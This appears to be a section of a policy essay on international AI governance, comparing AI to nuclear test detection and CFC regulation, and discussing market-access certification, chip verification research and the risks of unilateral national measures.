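In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to detect because a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock shakes the ground about as much as a magnitude 4 earthquake, and thousands of those happen every year. The experts thought about 170 stations on land could identify explosions of five kilotons or more. American test data from that autumn soon showed they had been too optimistic.

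The United States then started a research programme called Vela Uniform. In the 1960s it paid for about 120 standard seismograph stations in some 60 countries and shared the records. Scientists learned to tell explosions from earthquakes, partly because an explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with an equally strong first shock. The stations also helped geologists study how the Earth's plates move, so host countries benefited whether or not a ban followed.

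Work by one country gradually became joint work. An international group of scientists began designing a global monitoring system in 1976 and ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American nonprofit, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site. When negotiators finished the treaty in 1996, they could specify a network of 170 seismic stations and had good evidence that it would work.

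Seismology removed a technical objection that had helped to keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, but it didn't create the wish for a ban, which came more from the end of the Cold War. The seismic stations have since detected all six North Korean tests.

The comparison with AI fails on detection. An explosion sends a signal through the ground that other countries can record from far away. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to the building or the chips, and therefore the cooperation of the country they were checking. The work also took 38 years, far longer than most people expect to have with AI.

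### Spray cans before the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar limits, while the European Community made smaller cuts.

Manufacturers switched to other propellants, some of them cheaper. But the use of CFCs in foam, cooling and cleaning kept growing, and by the mid-1980s this growth had cancelled much of the reduction from the national bans.

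They did change what American companies wanted. The companies had already lost most of their spray can business and now faced further American rules that wouldn't apply to their European competitors. In September 1986 their industry group backed international limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had been pressing together for limits for several years, and British scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

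AI has no equivalent of the cheaper propellant. A customer who wants the most capable model can't get the same work from a less capable one, and governments see AI as a source of military power, which they never did with CFCs. Companies could still come to want international rules, as they did with CFCs, because a developer under strict rules at home has a reason to want them for its foreign rivals. SB 53 probably costs developers too little to have that effect.

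### Selling into a large market

Companies follow some EU rules worldwide, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels Effect. She argues that it depends on several conditions, including a market too big to abandon, regulators who can enforce strict rules, and a product that is expensive to split into regional versions.

Suppose the EU requires safety tests that cost $5 million per model, and making a separate model for Europe would cost a company $20 million. The company will test the model it sells everywhere. Now suppose the EU requires a three-month delay before release, and each month of earlier sales elsewhere is worth $200 million. The company will release the model elsewhere first, because it would lose $600 million by delaying everywhere. Rules about testing and documentation should therefore spread more easily than rules that slow a company down.

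Companies responded to the EU's privacy law in opposite ways in 2018. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers around the world. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America out of contracts with its Irish subsidiary so that the law wouldn't cover them. AI developers also split in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice and Meta refused. In 2024, Meta had decided not to release an image-handling model in Europe, citing uncertainty about the rules.

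### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using market access more deliberately. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met agreed minimum standards. Domestic regulators would still deal with the companies, so a country wouldn't have to show foreign inspectors its developers' secrets. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

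The organisation could require each country to enforce these bans as a condition of its own certificate. Countries are normally tempted to leave enforcement to others, but under this rule a country that ignored the bans would risk losing access to the other members' markets. Members could end the duty only by agreeing together to drop it.

Trager and colleagues took their model from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. In aviation, the United States began alone in 1992 by assessing whether other countries supervised their airlines properly. If a country fails the assessment, its airlines can't add new routes to the United States. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, began its own compulsory audits in 1999.

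A small group might be unable to put enough pressure on a country outside it. Suppose a country gains $3 billion a year by hosting developers who want lax rules, and it makes a 20 per cent profit on its exports. It will want a certificate only if the group's bans would stop more than $15 billion of its exports. And if the United States stayed out, few members would risk banning American goods.

Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban, because they can't tell from a car or a program whether an uncertified model helped design it. A ban on chip exports is easier to enforce. Trager and colleagues thought a summit could lead to agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. Three years later the organisation still doesn't exist, and Stan quotes Michael Kratsios rejecting "a globalist scheme of control".

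### Verification research that one funder could pay for

An agreement to limit training would need ways to check where the chips are and what they are doing. Location is easier to check. A trusted computer sends a coded challenge, which the chip answers using a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that uses a similar method.

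Checking what a chip is doing takes more work. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed this procedure:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on, a short code that changes if the weights change.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, with the data, the program and regular copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and compare their fingerprints with the record.
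4. They also rerun short stretches of the training to check that the record is genuine.

If a developer uses a share *f* of its chips for a secret run, and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of those is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 1 per cent, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from that 1 per cent. The number of checks needed is almost the same whether the data centre has 10,000 chips or a million. But the method doesn't cover data centres that inspectors don't know about, so researchers also work on tracking chips from the factory.

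Inspectors could also count the machines in the building, measure the electricity they use, and restrict the connections between groups of chips, since a large training run has to move far more data between chips than ordinary use does.

As of 2026, most of this is still research. Nobody appears to have publicly tested a complete system in a frontier data centre against engineers trying to cheat.

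A single foundation could pay for a smaller version of that test. At the prices assumed earlier, 64 advanced chips cost about $1.4 million a year and ten engineers cost $2.5 million. Half the engineers could build the checks while the others tried to defeat them. The total, roughly $4 million, is a third of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

Research by one side may not convince the other. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in one of its chips, after American legislators proposed compulsory location tracking. A funder could reduce this problem by publishing the equipment's designs and inviting Chinese scientists to try to defeat its security, much as the seismologists shared their records.

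### How acting alone can backfire

Computing can move quickly when one country restricts it. China had over 40 per cent of the world's bitcoin mining in the spring of 2021, when it began shutting the industry down. Miners moved their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and some carried on secretly in China. By about the end of the year, worldwide mining was back at its earlier level.

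AI developers are less mobile, since they depend on specialised staff and large numbers of customers. But they can rent computing power abroad. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and Chinese companies have been able to use chips in foreign data centres instead. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict that access, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

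Whether a company moves to avoid a rule depends on how much the rule costs it. If leaving California cost $500 million, a developer wouldn't leave to avoid $5 million a year in paperwork, but it might well leave to avoid a halt that cost $5 billion. A rule that applies to every model sold in a market, wherever the developer is based, removes much of the reason to move, though it doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

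National programmes can also increase rivalry. In 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and reported that they were less capable and less secure than American ones, and Howard Lutnick used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well have been right, but Chinese officials who see American testing used to promote American products have less reason to trust its results.

The rivalry goes well beyond testing. The November chip restrictions came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected them to test the two countries' fragile truce. AsiaOne reports that Bessent described a continued American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees safety this way could respond to every warning from its own testers by developing AI faster.

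### Measures that keep an agreement possible

Research on verification does the most to keep a later agreement possible, because negotiators can't quickly make up for years of missing technical work. Testing institutes and incident channels also help, since they give officials in rival countries something practical to discuss. How a government carries out a measure also affects the chances of agreement.

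| Measure | How to keep an agreement possible | What would make one harder |
|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | Use the same published methods on domestic and foreign models | Using results to promote domestic companies |
| Verification research | Publish designs and let rivals attack them | Adding tracking to chips that buyers can't inspect |
| Reporting and transparency rules | Accept equivalent reports from other countries | Requiring a different format in every country |
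| Incident channel | Agree in advance on what counts as an incident | Using an alert to embarrass the sender |
| Costly limits on development | Make them take effect when enough others join | Stopping alone while rivals catch up |

"Enough others" needs a careful definition. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty takes effect only when all 44 countries on a list have ratified it, and some of them, including the United States and China, still haven't. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controls, and it took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after it was signed. A two-thirds rule might not work for AI, because the United States alone may have that share of the world's AI computing. A better condition would name the United States and China and let most other countries join later.
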